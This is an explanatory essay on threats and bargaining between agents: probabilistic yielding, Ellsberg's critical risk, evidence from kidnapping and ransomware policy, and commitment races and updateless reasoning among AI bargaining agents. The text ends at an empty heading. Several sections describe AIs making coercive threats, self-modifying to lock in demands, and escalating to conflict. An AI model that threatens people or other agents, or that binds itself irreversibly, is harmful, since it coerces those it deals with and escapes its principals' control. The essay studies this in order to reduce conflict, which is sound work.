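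In the discussion of Udell's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo asked whether someone could exploit the rule by pretending to have convenient preferences. Tom Shlomi, who had explained the rule there, replied that nearly every method of reaching efficient bargains is open to such lies. He thinks money is often a good enough guide to what each side wants when everything being bargained over has a price. He also warns about agents modified for bargaining, such as one built to like pressing the button, in which case Bob should calculate with Alice's preferences.

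When the target knows nothing about the threatener's payoffs, the advice accompanying the rule is never to give in. A target that knows a little can yield sometimes, but rarely enough to make the threat unprofitable under every plausible estimate of those payoffs. For example, if pressing might cost Alice anything from $100 to $500, Bob should assume $100 and pay at most 9% of the time.

This advice is dangerous if the message is a warning, like the mortgage lender's letter. In that case *b* and *c* are equal, so under the formula the target should never yield, even though refusing deters nobody. An agent has to establish that a message is a threat before it applies the formula.

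Sometimes the target can't see clearly what the other side has taken. Wolitzky's *Unobserved-Offers Bargaining* studies such cases, including an employer who must decide whether to fire a worker without observing exactly how hard the worker tried. Suppose Bob mistakes a $5 offer for a $4 one, or the reverse, 30% of the time. To keep the $5 offer at least as good for Alice, he can accept apparent $4 offers at most 63% of the time, down from 83% when he sees offers correctly. At that rate, he will also mistakenly refuse about 11% of her $5 offers.

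### Does the threatener care about the average?

The formula assumes that Alice compares her average gain from threatening with her gain from being fair. If she dislikes risk, a lower chance of refusal is enough to deter her. But if she urgently needs $1,000 and hardly cares about another $500 of debt, a one-in-three chance of getting the money may look attractive. The amounts in the formula should therefore measure how much each outcome matters to her, which may differ a lot from its dollar value.

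Alice may also ignore Bob's policy, or she may have committed herself before she learned of it. DiGiovanni (2023), in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory*, considers this the main weakness in proposals to reject unfair demands in proportion to their unfairness. Bob avoids adapting his policy to Alice's so that she can't exploit him, and she may reason the same way.

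DiGiovanni also explains why an agent might refuse to take part in Yudkowsky's original procedure, in which both sides make a series of gradually worse offers until they meet. An aggressive AI that expects its opponent to back down and doesn't much mind a fight may refuse because a procedure that prevents the worst fights would give its opponent less to fear from asking for more. The opponent could promise not to ask for more than it would have without the procedure, but it would have to prove what it would have done in a situation that never arose.

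### How much disagreement about fairness costs

Probabilistic yielding enforces a standard of fairness that Bob must already have chosen, because the formula depends on *b*, the amount he thinks Alice should get. In the button case we set *b* at zero. Under the CoCo value, which is higher for Alice because of the damage she can do, *b* would be $4,750. The formula then gives a result above 1, so Bob would always pay the $1,000, which is less than he thinks Alice should get.

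In simple cases, self-interest may lead both parties to an equal split. In a model by the economist Rasmusen, each party chooses how tough to be, and more toughness always raises the risk that the talks break down. The only equilibrium is an equal split, because whoever has the larger share has more to lose from a breakdown. However, if one party is more averse to risk, it gets less than half.

When ideas of fairness differ widely, the rule destroys much of the amount being shared. In the table, Alice and Bob are dividing $10, and each thinks their own fair share is more than half. Alice offers Bob what she thinks he deserves, and he applies the formula.

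| Each thinks it deserves | Bob accepts with probability just below | Average loss out of $10 | Average loss with an agreed lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 67% | $3.33 | $2 |
| $7 | 43% | $5.71 | $4 |
| $8 | 25% | $7.50 | $6 |
| $9 | 11% | $8.89 | $8 |

The last column shows what they could save by talking first. As Shlomi notes, two agents that both follow the rule can agree on a lottery over Alice's split, Bob's split and no deal. If each thinks it deserves $6, they could give each split a 40% chance and accept a 20% chance of getting nothing. Each then averages $4, which is what the other thought it should have. (In practice both would take slightly less, so that neither gains by exaggerating.)

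This also answers Dagon's question of why an agent that can influence offers by rejecting them should stop at a fair share instead of holding out for more. If Alice reasons as Bob does and they both hold out for $8, each averages only $2. But this answer holds only if the other side does reason similarly. An agent does better by holding out for $8 against someone who would give in to that demand.

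Bob might try to reduce the waste by lowering his idea of a fair share each time a deal falls through. Alice could then bring him down to $4 just by continuing to refuse deals. But if he never adjusts, he can't learn from an honest partner who has noticed something he overlooked, such as that she did most of the work. Discussing reasons is safer than reacting to refusals, because a good reason would persuade him even if Alice had nothing to gain from it.

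Two people dividing $10 have an obvious midpoint, but companies negotiating over price, delivery, liability and exclusive rights may each have a defensible idea of fairness that the other finds outrageous. The rule could then waste almost as much as never yielding. *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (DiGiovanni, 2026) therefore favours changes to bargaining that make conflict less damaging without requiring the parties to agree on what is fair.

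## When is giving in the better policy?

Alice demands $1,000 from Bob and threatens to destroy $10,000 if he refuses. Once she has made this threat, paying saves Bob money unless she is very likely to be bluffing. The main reason to refuse is that people are less likely to threaten Bob if they expect him to refuse. How much this matters depends on how many threats his known policy of refusing prevents, and some people will threaten him anyway.

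### A single threat

The economist Daniel Ellsberg analysed the choice between paying and refusing in a series of public lectures in 1959. Casselman retells one of Ellsberg's examples in *Daniel Ellsberg and the science of extortion*. An elderly woman handed a New York bank teller a note saying that she had two men in the bank and a glass of acid to throw at him. The teller, who could see about ninety customers and a water glass of colourless liquid, gave her $3,420.

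The teller didn't have to be sure that the liquid was acid. In Ellsberg's analysis, every threat has a *critical risk*, and the target should yield if the chance that the threatener carries out the threat is higher than this:

critical risk = loss from yielding / loss from an executed threat.

Casselman illustrates this by giving the teller a loss of 0 if he refuses and nothing happens, 20 if he hands over the money, and 100 if she throws the acid. His expected loss from refusing is 100 times the chance that she throws it, so handing over the money is better if that chance is above 1/5.

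Bob's critical risk is $1,000/$10,000, or 10%. If he thinks there is a 15% chance that Alice will press the button, refusing costs him $1,500 on average, so he should pay. If he thinks the chance is 5%, refusing costs him $500 on average, so he should refuse.

Alice therefore doesn't need a fully credible threat. To get $1,000, she has to persuade Bob that the chance she will carry it out is above 10%, and to get $100, only that it is above 1%. Ellsberg (1968), in *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail*, lists four ways to make a costly threat plausible. The threatener can bind herself irrevocably or put up a forfeit, which are both commitments of the kind Schelling described. She can also make the victim unsure of what would be rational for her, or she can seem or be irrational. The last two ways need no contract. If Alice behaves erratically enough, Bob may be unable to rule out a 10% chance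 that she will give up $500 to ruin him.

The formula assumes that Alice won't press the button once Bob has paid. If there is a 5% chance that she presses it anyway, paying costs Bob $1,000 plus 5% of his remaining $9,000, or $1,450 on average, which raises the critical risk to 14.5%.

The formula's result also depends on whose losses are counted. The teller could protect his own face by handing over the bank's money, so he had strong reason to comply. A software agent has no body or money of its own to lose, so it can calculate a critical risk only if its principal has told it how bad each outcome would be.

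### From one threat to a policy

Now suppose that 100 people would threaten Bob if they knew that he always pays. Paying them all costs $100,000. If they know that he always refuses, only some of them will threaten him, and only some of those will carry out the threat. On average, refusing is the cheaper policy if

(share of threats that refusal fails to deter) × (chance of execution) × (harm) < (demand).

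With a harm of $10,000 and a demand of $1,000, refusing is the better policy only if the first two numbers multiply to less than 0.1. The table shows Bob's average loss from refusing, for each threat he would have faced if he were known to pay. Paying would cost him $1,000 each time.

| Threats that refusal fails to deter | Chance of execution | Average loss from refusing | Cheaper policy |
|---|---|---|---|
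| 5% | 100% | $500 | Refuse |
| 20% | 40% | $800 | Refuse |
| 20% | 100% | $2,000 | Pay |
| 50% | 10% | $500 | Refuse |
| 50% | 50% | $2,500 | Pay |
| 100% | 100% | $10,000 | Pay |

If every threatener who isn't deterred carries out the threat, refusing is worthwhile only if it deters more than nine threats in ten. The threshold is this high because the threatened harm is much larger than the demand. If Alice wanted $5,000, deterring just over half of the threats would be enough.

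Bob can easily get the second number wrong. Suppose that 70 of the 100 threateners are bluffing and 30 are sincere. Once Bob is known for refusing, the bluffers give up because they have nothing to gain, and half of the sincere threateners give up too. The remaining 15 all carry out their threats, and Bob loses $150,000, whereas paying everyone would have cost him $100,000. But if he had multiplied the 15% who remain by the 30% of the original threateners who were sincere, he would have expected to lose only $45,000. The people who still threaten a known refuser are likely to be the most dangerous ones, so past experience with a group that included many bluffers is a poor guide to them.

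So far, the number of threateners has been fixed. *Factors of extortion scenarios* points out that giving in may cost much more than the sum demanded, because it encourages others to make threats. Say that each payment attracts *m* new threats on average, and that Bob pays those too. His first payment then costs him a total of $1,000 × (1 + *m* + *m*² + …) = $1,000/(1−*m*). If *m* is 0.5, the total is $2,000, and refusing is better if the first two numbers multiply to less than 0.2. If *m* is 0.9, the total is $10,000, as much as the button would destroy. Refusing is then at least as good even if it deters none of the original threats and all of them are sincere.

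Paying can also be pointless when several people make threats at once. If ten people each have a button like Alice's and each demand $1,000, paying them all costs Bob everything he owns, and if he pays only nine, the tenth can still ruin him. Baumann tentatively concludes that threateners would gain little by competing, because their victim would do better to adopt a general policy of never giving in.

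Bob could also announce publicly that he never pays, so that he would be embarrassed if he did. If the embarrassment would be as bad as losing $3,000, yielding costs him $4,000 in all, and his critical risk rises from 10% to 40%. This makes him harder to threaten, but if Alice still convinces him to pay, he is $3,000 worse off than without the announcement.

If Bob yielded with some probability, he would reduce his losses from threats he fails to deter, though not by much when the threatener loses little by carrying out the threat.

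### When refusing achieves little

A *responsive threatener* makes a threat only if it expects to gain from it, given the target's policy. If everyone who might threaten Bob is responsive and knows his policy, he can refuse every threat and never suffer for it. An unresponsive threatener makes the threat whatever Bob's policy is. It may have committed itself before it learned anything about him, or it may be a program that sends the same demand to every address on a list. Refusing does not deter such a threatener, so Bob again has to compare the chance that the threat will be carried out with the critical risk.

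A responsive threatener that can't see its target's policy will behave like an unresponsive one. So if Bob can pay in secret, paying may not attract other threateners, which makes it less harmful to him. But the threatener he pays always knows. In the 1980s, for example, the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran to free Americans held in Lebanon. The kidnappers released individual hostages and took more, which gave them a "bank account" of people to trade (Jenkins 2018, *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*).

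A one-off encounter favours giving in only if Bob's policy has no influence on whether Alice threatens him. Giving in can't hurt him in later encounters, since there won't be any, but Alice may be able to predict his policy before she decides whether to make her only threat.

A very large harm also favours paying. If Alice demands $1,000 and could cause $1 million of damage, Bob should refuse only if refusing leaves him with less than a one-in-a-thousand chance of that damage. But threateners often choose both the demand and the harm. If Bob's agent always pays when the harm is at least 100 times the demand, a responsive threatener will choose a harm and a demand that meet that ratio. So a principal should treat the size of the harm as a sufficient reason to pay only if the threatener would have made the threat anyway.

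Warnings, such as the mortgage lender's letter, are the simplest case. Refusing to pay has no deterrent effect, and the lender will almost certainly foreclose, so the borrower should pay if the payments cost less than losing the house.

All of these conditions have to be in the policy before any threat arrives. If Alice knows that Bob refuses threats and she threatens him anyway, his policy has failed to deter her, and he will be tempted to conclude that she is unresponsive and that he should pay. But if he reasons this way about every threat, he will pay everyone who threatens him. His agent therefore needs some evidence of unresponsiveness other than the threat itself.

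### Boulders, and agents that pose as boulders

If a boulder rolls down a hillside towards your car, you should swerve. Your policy has no effect on the boulder's path, and swerving won't cause more boulders to roll at you. This is a counterexample to one argument for refusing threats, which is that a target should respond to a threat in the same way whatever is behind it, even a stone with "Threat" painted on it, because otherwise people will send more stones.

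This creates a loophole. If drivers swerve for boulders but stand firm against people, a person who wants the road has a reason to resemble a boulder. Alice could build a machine that presses the button unless someone pays and can't respond to anything else. She could also send an employee with no authority to change the terms, as companies do when they tell customer service staff to reject complaints and never escalate them.

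The usual reply is that the target should consider why the boulder is there. If rain loosened it, the target should swerve, but if someone pushed it because drivers swerve, it is a threat from that person and the target should treat it as one. The same applies when Alice sends a machine or an employee, because she still collects the money.

The reply applies only when Bob can find out where the boulder came from, and often he can't. Suppose he faces 100 natural boulders, and that swerving costs $1,000 while being hit costs $10,000. If he never swerves, he loses $1 million. If he always swerves, he loses $100,000 plus $1,000 for every impostor that his policy attracts. Always swerving is cheaper as long as it attracts fewer than 900 impostors, or nine for every natural boulder.

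With 300 impostors, always swerving costs Bob $400,000. If he could tell every impostor from a natural boulder, and the impostors knew it, they would stay away and he would lose only the $100,000 from swerving for natural boulders. He should therefore be willing to pay up to $300,000 for a perfect test.

One promising test is to look at what the other party does when there is nobody to influence. Natural boulders also roll down empty roads, and a lender also repossesses houses whose owners have vanished. An agent that harms only targets who can pay is probably just pretending that it would act regardless. The test is imperfect, since a determined impostor could ruin a few penniless targets to build a convincing record, but having to do so would at least make the pretense harder.

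### Do kidnappers respond to refusal?

Governments have taken different positions on ransoms for decades, so kidnapping offers some evidence on how much refusal deters threats. The United States has officially refused to make concessions to terrorist kidnappers since 1973, when the group Black September held two American diplomats in Khartoum and demanded, among other things, the release of Robert Kennedy's assassin. President Nixon said publicly that the country would not give in to blackmail, and hours later the kidnappers killed both diplomats and a Belgian official.

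The strongest evidence for refusing comes from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They compared three groups of countries: the United States and the United Kingdom, the rest of the European Union, and ten countries with a reputation for making concessions, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. The second and third groups overlap. Jenkins reports how often kidnappers of each group's citizens obtained concessions:

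| Nationality of the hostages | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| United Kingdom | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union without the United Kingdom | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries known for concessions | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Brandt and colleagues used a statistical model that treats kidnappings as random events with an average rate and looks for dates when that rate changed. They then estimated how kidnappers' earlier successes affected the rate. Successful negotiations encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more over the whole period from 1978 to 2013.

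In Horner (2016), *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off*, Sandler describes the effect as "trading one for one", meaning that for each hostage a government gets back by giving in, kidnappers take roughly one more. He claims that there would have been more victims if the United States had paid, not that refusing keeps people safe. Americans were still the most frequent victims in the data, with 84 taken since 2001, and he expects terrorists to keep kidnapping them for publicity.

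Jenkins, who began studying hostage negotiations at the RAND Corporation in 1972, is less convinced that refusing concessions deters kidnappers. He counted 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016 in the Global Terrorism Database. There were 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s and 118 in the 1990s (with 1993 missing), so there was no obvious fall after the US policy began. The database has 149 cases involving British citizens over the same period, 143 involving French citizens and 108 involving Germans, so the United States and Britain, the two countries that most clearly refuse concessions, top the list.

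These totals can't settle the question. They don't account for how many people from each country live or travel in dangerous places, or for how much terrorists hate each government. And with an average of only eight kidnappings of Americans a year, even a large effect would be hard to see. Brandt and colleagues ask the right question, since they try to estimate what would have happened under a different policy. But Jenkins suspects that geography may explain part of their result. After 2001, many of the victims were in former French North Africa, where kidnappers could find Europeans more easily than Americans or Britons.

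Two other studies support Jenkins. In 2015, Loertscher and Milton at West Point found little sign that jihadist groups choose victims by nationality. The groups seem mostly to take whoever is within reach. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken hostage. It attributes kidnappings mainly to instability in places such as Iraq, Syria and Yemen.

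The findings conflict less if ransoms encourage the kidnapping of all nationalities. Loertscher and Milton allow that a ransom might lead a group to expand its operations without targeting any particular nationality. A French payment would then endanger Americans too, and an American refusal would protect the French as much as anyone. Comparing countries would show no benefit from refusing, even if a refusal by every country would reduce kidnapping. This can't explain everything, because Brandt and colleagues also found that kidnappings increased specifically for citizens of countries that conceded.

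### Why a known refusal can fail

Jenkins's cases also suggest why refusing might deter so few kidnappers. Some probably didn't know about the policy, such as the remote tribal groups and individuals, some of them mentally ill, who carried out 18 of the 356 kidnappings. Others may not have believed it, since the United States let families, companies and foreign governments make concessions for American hostages. Unidentified kidnappers carried out another 118. Most of them seem to have been criminal gangs seeking cash, who wouldn't care whether a government or an employer paid.

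Many terrorists gain from a kidnapping even when nobody pays. They get publicity, embarrass a government or use the hostages as shields against bombing. Some make demands they know the government will reject, so they can blame it when they kill the hostages. In terms of Alice's button, these terrorists would gain something by pressing it, so their message is at least partly a warning.

This helps explain why Jenkins finds better evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping than that refusals deter it. A group that wants both money and publicity will kidnap more people if it gets money, but may not stop if it gets only publicity. In Brazil, the government released 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969, then 40 for the German ambassador and 70 for the Swiss one. In neighbouring Uruguay, the government refused, but kidnappings continued. According to Jenkins, the kidnappings in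 these countries ended because governments destroyed the groups responsible, often by brutal means.

In the United States, families routinely pay ransoms, but kidnapping for ransom is rare because the police usually catch the kidnappers. A target may therefore be able to give in without encouraging more threats if someone else reliably punishes the threatener afterwards.

### What refusing costs the hostages

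A comparison of the two policies must also account for the chance that a hostage is killed. Loertscher and Milton found that jihadist groups killed 47% of their American hostages and 12% of those from other Western countries. New America's researchers found that eight in ten hostages from the European Union held by such groups came home, compared with one in three Britons and one in four Americans.

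We can roughly combine these figures with the largest deterrent effect that Brandt and colleagues report. If concessions lead to 87% more kidnappings, a country that refuses would have about 53 people kidnapped for every 100 kidnapped from a similar country that concedes.

| | Country that concedes | Country that refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Hostages taken | 100 | 53 |
| Share killed | 12% | 47% |
| Hostages killed | 12 | 25 |

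On these numbers, refusing saves 47 people from captivity but leads to 13 more deaths. Refusing would save lives only if kidnappers killed fewer than about 22% of the hostages whose government refused.

The calculation probably overstates how many hostages die because a government refuses to pay. Jenkins thinks jihadists' hostility towards the United States explains part of the high death rate, and they would presumably kill some Americans even if the government paid. The table also leaves out what the kidnappers do with the money. Jenkins suggests thinking of a ransom as the number of AK-47 rifles it would buy. Still, a government can't show that refusing is better just by showing that it reduces kidnapping. It also has to count what happens to people who are kidnapped anyway.

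### Ransomware and payment bans

Ransomware attackers usually want money, so a policy of refusing should deter them more than it deters terrorists. But they lock the files before the victim hears from them. They can then carry out the threat by withholding the key, and they lose almost nothing by doing so. If they therefore carry it out close to 100% of the time, and the damage is ten times the ransom, refusing is the better policy only if it deters more than 90% of attacks.

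A single company will rarely achieve that, because attackers often don't know its policy when they strike. The company also bears only part of the cost of paying. Suppose that each payment attracts 0.9 new attacks on average and that all victims pay. One payment of $1,000 then eventually leads to nine more. If one in ten of those falls on the company that paid first, it loses $1,900 in total and other victims lose $8,100. Paying can be the best choice for each company even when all would be better off if none paid. Baumann similarly describes measures against extortion as a public good, because everyone benefits and each would prefer that somebody else bear the cost.

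One solution is a legal ban on payments, which makes refusal common and public, so attackers can learn of it before they choose their targets. In July 2025 the British government announced plans to ban public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure from paying ransoms. Other businesses could still pay.

The history of kidnapping gives two reasons for caution about such plans. First, Italy and Colombia both outlawed ransom payments for a time, with little apparent effect, and Jenkins warns that a ban may lead people to negotiate in secret. Second, when only some targets refuse to pay, threateners can move to the rest. Argentina's government refused kidnappers' demands in the early 1970s, so guerrillas kidnapped company executives instead. The companies paid, and ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. A ban that covers hospitals but not manufacturers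 could likewise shift attacks from hospitals to manufacturers.

Victims can also prepare for threats in ways that reduce the damage from refusing. If Bob keeps backups that reduce the damage from $10,000 to $2,000, his critical risk rises from 10% to 50%. Refusing is then worthwhile if it deters more than half of the threats, even if every remaining threatener is sincere. Unlike a reputation for refusing, backups also help against an unresponsive attacker.

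### What carries over to software agents

Some threateners will probably respond more to a software agent's policy than kidnappers do to a government's. Someone planning to threaten Bob's agent may be able to try the threat on a copy first and see that it fails. The agent can also follow its policy more consistently than a government can, with no grieving families or secret diplomacy to make that policy unclear.

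The same copying makes it harder to treat an encounter as a one-off. If thousands of principals use the same model, whoever gets $1,000 out of Bob's agent has learned how to get $1,000 out of the others. Even if Bob never meets that threatener again, other copies of his agent will. Like the ransomware victim, Bob bears only part of the harm from paying. A company that supplies bargaining agents therefore has a stronger reason than any of its customers to make them refuse.

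Automated threateners can be responsive to refusal only in the long run. A program that sends a million identical demands doesn't adjust to Bob's policy, but the person running it will stop if it makes no money. Bob's refusal alone hardly affects that decision, while refusal by every agent running the same model might. The share of threats that refusal fails to deter therefore depends on how many targets refuse and for how long.

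The death rates of hostages do not apply to ordinary commercial disputes, where the harm is usually financial and may be closer in size to the demand. This difference favours refusing more often. Catching those who make threats is probably as important in these disputes as catching kidnappers is in hostage cases. A platform that can identify and exclude threateners may protect its users better than any policy the users adopt. But a program can return under a new name much more easily than a guerrilla group can, so the platform would have to prevent this.

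A supplier of software agents could also measure deterrence much better than Jenkins could from eight kidnappings a year. It could publish a policy of refusal in one market and a policy of paying small demands in another, and count the threats in each. The two markets would need different threateners. Otherwise, some would move from agents that refuse to agents that pay, as the guerrillas did in Argentina, and refusal would seem to prevent threats that it had only redirected.

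## What happens when both sides commit?

Bob's policies for answering threats deter Alice only if she considers them before deciding what to demand, but either of them may commit first. Suppose they have $10 to divide, and each can lock their agent into demanding $6. If Alice does this and Bob's agent finds out before committing to anything, the best it can do is accept $4. The same is true for Alice's agent if Bob commits first. If both lock in $6, their demands add up to $12 and neither gets anything. The table shows what each receives, with Alice's amount first.

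| | Bob commits to $6 | Bob stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| Alice commits to $6 | $0, $0 | $6, $4 |
| Alice stays flexible | $4, $6 | $5, $5 |

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, calls this a *commitment race*. He describes agents that choose purely by expected consequences, regardless of how they came to face their options. He writes that such agents are both bullies and cowards. They threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they have enough of a reputation to protect. Whoever commits first largely controls what the others do, so they all want to commit as early as possible.

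### How often do the demands clash?

The game in the table has one equilibrium in which Alice always commits and Bob never does, and another with the roles reversed. Each shopkeeper prefers the one in which they commit. There is also a symmetric equilibrium, in which each commits with the same probability *q*. If Alice commits, she gets $6 when Bob stays flexible and nothing when he commits too, so she averages 6(1−*q*) dollars. If she stays flexible, she gets $4 when Bob commits and $5 when he doesn't, so she averages 4*q* + 5(1−*q*), or 5 − *q*. These averages must be equal in the symmetric equilibrium, so *q* is 0.2.

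Talks then fail 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), and each shopkeeper averages $4.80. If neither could commit, each would get $5.

The failure rate rises quickly above 4% if the agents can lock in larger demands. When the demand is a share *d* of the money, the same calculation gives *q* = 2*d* − 1.

| Demand that each can lock in | Chance that each commits | Chance that talks fail | Average for each |
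|---|---|---|---|
| $6 | 20% | 4% | $4.80 |
| $7 | 40% | 16% | $4.20 |
| $8 | 60% | 36% | $3.20 |
| $9 | 80% | 64% | $1.80 |

Talks fail less often when failure is worse for both sides. If two clashing $6 demands also cost each side $5, each would commit only 10% of the time, and talks would fail 1% of the time.

However, all of these figures assume that Alice and Bob judge each other correctly. Suppose that in the original game, each believes the other commits only 10% of the time. Each then expects $5.40 from committing and $4.90 from staying flexible, so both commit and get nothing. The harm from conflict therefore doesn't guarantee that capable agents will avoid it. As *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* points out, agents that are uncertain about each other may find the risk worth taking, even though both will regret the result.

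### Committing before you know enough

A commitment race may have no winner, because it takes time to find out what the other side has done. DiGiovanni, writing for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a group that works on preventing conflict between powerful AIs, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of some resource. Neither can verify the other's commitment until some time after it was made, and during that delay both may lock in the demand.

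Suppose verifying a commitment takes ten minutes, and each AI commits at a random moment within the same hour unless it has already verified the other's commitment. They clash if the two moments are less than ten minutes apart, which happens about 31% of the time. If both hurry to commit in the first ten minutes, they always clash.

Kokotajlo argues that which agent commits first depends on how much each has learned about the other when it commits, not necessarily on the clock. Bob's agent might lose the race just by thinking about Alice's agent. Once it works out that Alice's agent is certain to demand $6, its best response is to accept $4, and if Alice's agent can predict this, it will make the demand. Bob's agent can avoid this by committing before it has thought much about Alice's agent. Both agents would gain if they learned more before committing, but each has a reason to commit while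 it still knows very little.

Early commitments can clash even if neither agent is greedy. Kokotajlo imagines two AIs that each commit to punishing anyone who bullies them, but with different ideas of what counts as bullying. One defines it as demanding more than Nash's bargaining solution would give, while the other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have hoped to get. When they meet many years later, they end up in an all-out war.

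The two solutions can differ even in a simple case. Suppose Alice and Bob have a $10 grant to divide, and its rules allow Bob at most $5. Nash's solution gives them $5 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each of them two-thirds of the most they could get, which is $6.67 of a possible $10 for Alice and $3.33 of a possible $5 for Bob. If Alice's agent insists on $6.67 and Bob's on $5, they are asking for $11.67 in total, and each can cite a respectable theory under which the other is demanding too much.

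Kokotajlo argues that even intelligent agents might make such crude commitments, because the pressure to be early pushes them to commit sooner than would otherwise be wise. At that point they may know less than the people now worrying about them. Threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, but they could be more common among AIs, partly because people find it hard to bind themselves. As a toddler, a friend of Kokotajlo's used to threaten to hold her breath until her parents gave her candy, and luckily she couldn't commit to it. An AI may only have to alter its own code to make such a commitment. Kokotajlo adds that some AIs may be harder to retaliate against than people are, and may worry less about their reputations.

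Kokotajlo isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem. He is mainly concerned with very powerful AIs, and some of his reasons are weaker for two shopkeepers' agents on a commercial platform, where a court or the platform can punish whoever behaves badly. But a principal can write a fixed demand into even a simple agent, and two principals can easily do this without knowing about each other.

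A platform could impose a cooling-off period, during which each agent announces its demand but can still withdraw it. Alice and Bob would then see that their demands were incompatible before either became final. But each would want the other to withdraw, so the race might just move to the end of the period. Alice and Bob could also agree in advance to renegotiate under set conditions if their demands clash.

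*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally proposed a simpler remedy, that an agent should not simulate the other side until it has made its own commitment. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence.) Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in the argument. The essay now claims only that its solution might prevent a small overlap between two demands from escalating into a disaster. Refusing to simulate the other side protects an agent from an opponent that tries to exploit what it sees, but if both refuse, both commit blind, as in the first table.

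DiGiovanni plans to test whether current language models endorse irreversible commitments without considering safer alternatives, including in simulated diplomacy. A principal can already run a simpler version of this test by asking what its agent would do if the other side had irreversibly committed to the same demand first.

### Would anyone threaten an updateless agent?

Some decision theorists think that well-designed agents would not get caught in these races. They favour *updateless* agents, which follow the policy that would have been best before they learned anything about their situation.

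For example, suppose a man who can predict your behaviour tosses a coin. On tails, he gives you $1,000, but only if he predicts that you would have paid him $100 on heads. The coin lands on heads, and he asks for the $100. Paying him now gains you nothing. But before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $450 on average (half of $1,000 minus half of $100), so an updateless agent pays.

By the same reasoning, an updateless agent may refuse to pay Alice even after she has made her threat, because refusing was the best policy before she made it. Bob doesn't need a contract to make his refusal credible, because his agent will stick to that policy when the threat arrives.

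The definition of an updateless agent doesn't guarantee that it never gives in to threats or that nobody threatens it, though this argument is often summarised as saying both. An updateless agent refuses only if its initial beliefs imply that refusing will prevent enough threats. If it started out believing that most threateners ignore their targets' policies, its best policy might be to give in.

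The more serious difficulty is that Alice's agent can be updateless too. Before it knows anything about Bob, it may decide that its best policy is to threaten him regardless of his, since he would then gain nothing by refusing. The table shows the outcomes for Alice and Bob when each has two possible policies.

| | Bob refuses everyone | Bob pays only threateners who ignore his policy |
|---|---|---|
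| Alice threatens Bob whatever his policy is | −$500, −$10,000 | +$1,000, −$1,000 |
| Alice threatens Bob only if he would pay her | $0, $0 | $0, $0 |

Alice does better by adapting to Bob's policy if he refuses everyone, and Bob does better by adapting to hers if she threatens him whatever his policy. Each therefore wants the other to adapt, and if neither does, Alice presses the button and Bob is ruined. Alice gains on average by threatening him whatever his policy if she thinks there is less than a two-thirds chance that he refuses everyone.

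*Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* grants that being updateless can stop an agent from making commitments that overlook basic contingencies, but argues that the agent still has an incentive to limit how far its decisions depend on the other side's. Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once. When he first learned of the idea, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't bind himself.

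Defenders correctly answer that an updateless agent can read all of Alice's code, as long as it doesn't let her exploit what it reads. But this doesn't settle the dispute. If Bob's agent reads that Alice's will press the button regardless, it must either change its answer, which rewards her for her policy, or refuse and let Bob lose $10,000.

A better answer is probabilistic yielding. Bob's agent accepts a demand for $6 with probability just under 5/6, no matter how early Alice committed to it, so she gains nothing by committing early.

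But Alice has to expect this response. Suppose she thinks that one agent in ten will accept $4 and that the rest will follow the rule. She expects about $5.10 from demanding $6, so she commits, and about 15% of her talks fail. The rule limits the damage from a clash much better than outright refusal does, but doesn't prevent one.

### Does anything favour the target?

Since both sides can use the same reasoning, the outcome depends on whether some other difference between them favours targets or threateners.

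One possible difference is that targets have more allies. *Factors of extortion scenarios* suggests that most agents would want threats to be rare if they didn't know whether they would make or receive them. An updateless agent might even refrain from a threat that it knows would succeed, because before it knew its position, it was just as likely to be the target. For an agent with an equal chance of being Alice or Bob, a successful button threat is worth nothing on average, since one gains the $1,000 that the other loses. A failed threat costs $5,250 on average.

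Baumann notes that this argument requires agents' decisions to be strongly correlated, so that one agent's restraint is evidence that others will do the same. It also assumes that $1,000 matters equally to Alice and Bob. If the money matters far more to Alice, a successful threat could be worth making even for someone with an equal chance of being either of them. An agent that has only ever been in Alice's position may also see no reason to consider Bob's.

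Another suggestion is that aggressive agents will destroy each other. In the $10 game, two agents that both demand $6 get nothing, while flexible agents always get something. But as aggressive agents become rarer, they do better. Suppose agents meet at random, and the more successful kind becomes more common:

| Share of agents that commit to $6 | Average for those that commit | Average for flexible agents |
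|---|---|---|
| 10% | $5.40 | $4.90 |
| 20% | $4.80 | $4.80 |
| 30% | $4.20 | $4.70 |

The population settles at 20% aggressive agents, with 4% of meetings ending in a clash. Competition therefore limits the number of aggressive agents but doesn't eliminate them. If clashes were fatal instead of unprofitable, fewer would survive, but some would as long as they rarely met each other.

Even sufficiently intelligent agents may not all work out the same solution. Intelligence helps with a fixed problem, but in bargaining each agent faces another agent that may be getting more intelligent too. As agents improve, they can get better both at cooperating and at getting a little more than their share. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* argues that there is no strong reason to expect advanced AIs to make bargaining decisions in similar enough ways to settle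 on the same fair demands. Two agents can accept the same decision theory and still start from different beliefs about whom they are likely to meet. They may also have to bargain long before they are intelligent enough to have solved the problem.

The case for a target never yielding is stronger when threateners can see its policy, lose a lot from a failed threat, and face other agents that punish extortion. Even then, the case depends on facts about the other agents that nobody can deduce from the definition of an updateless agent. A principal whose agent never yields should still plan for it to be threatened.

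### Answering a threat with a threat

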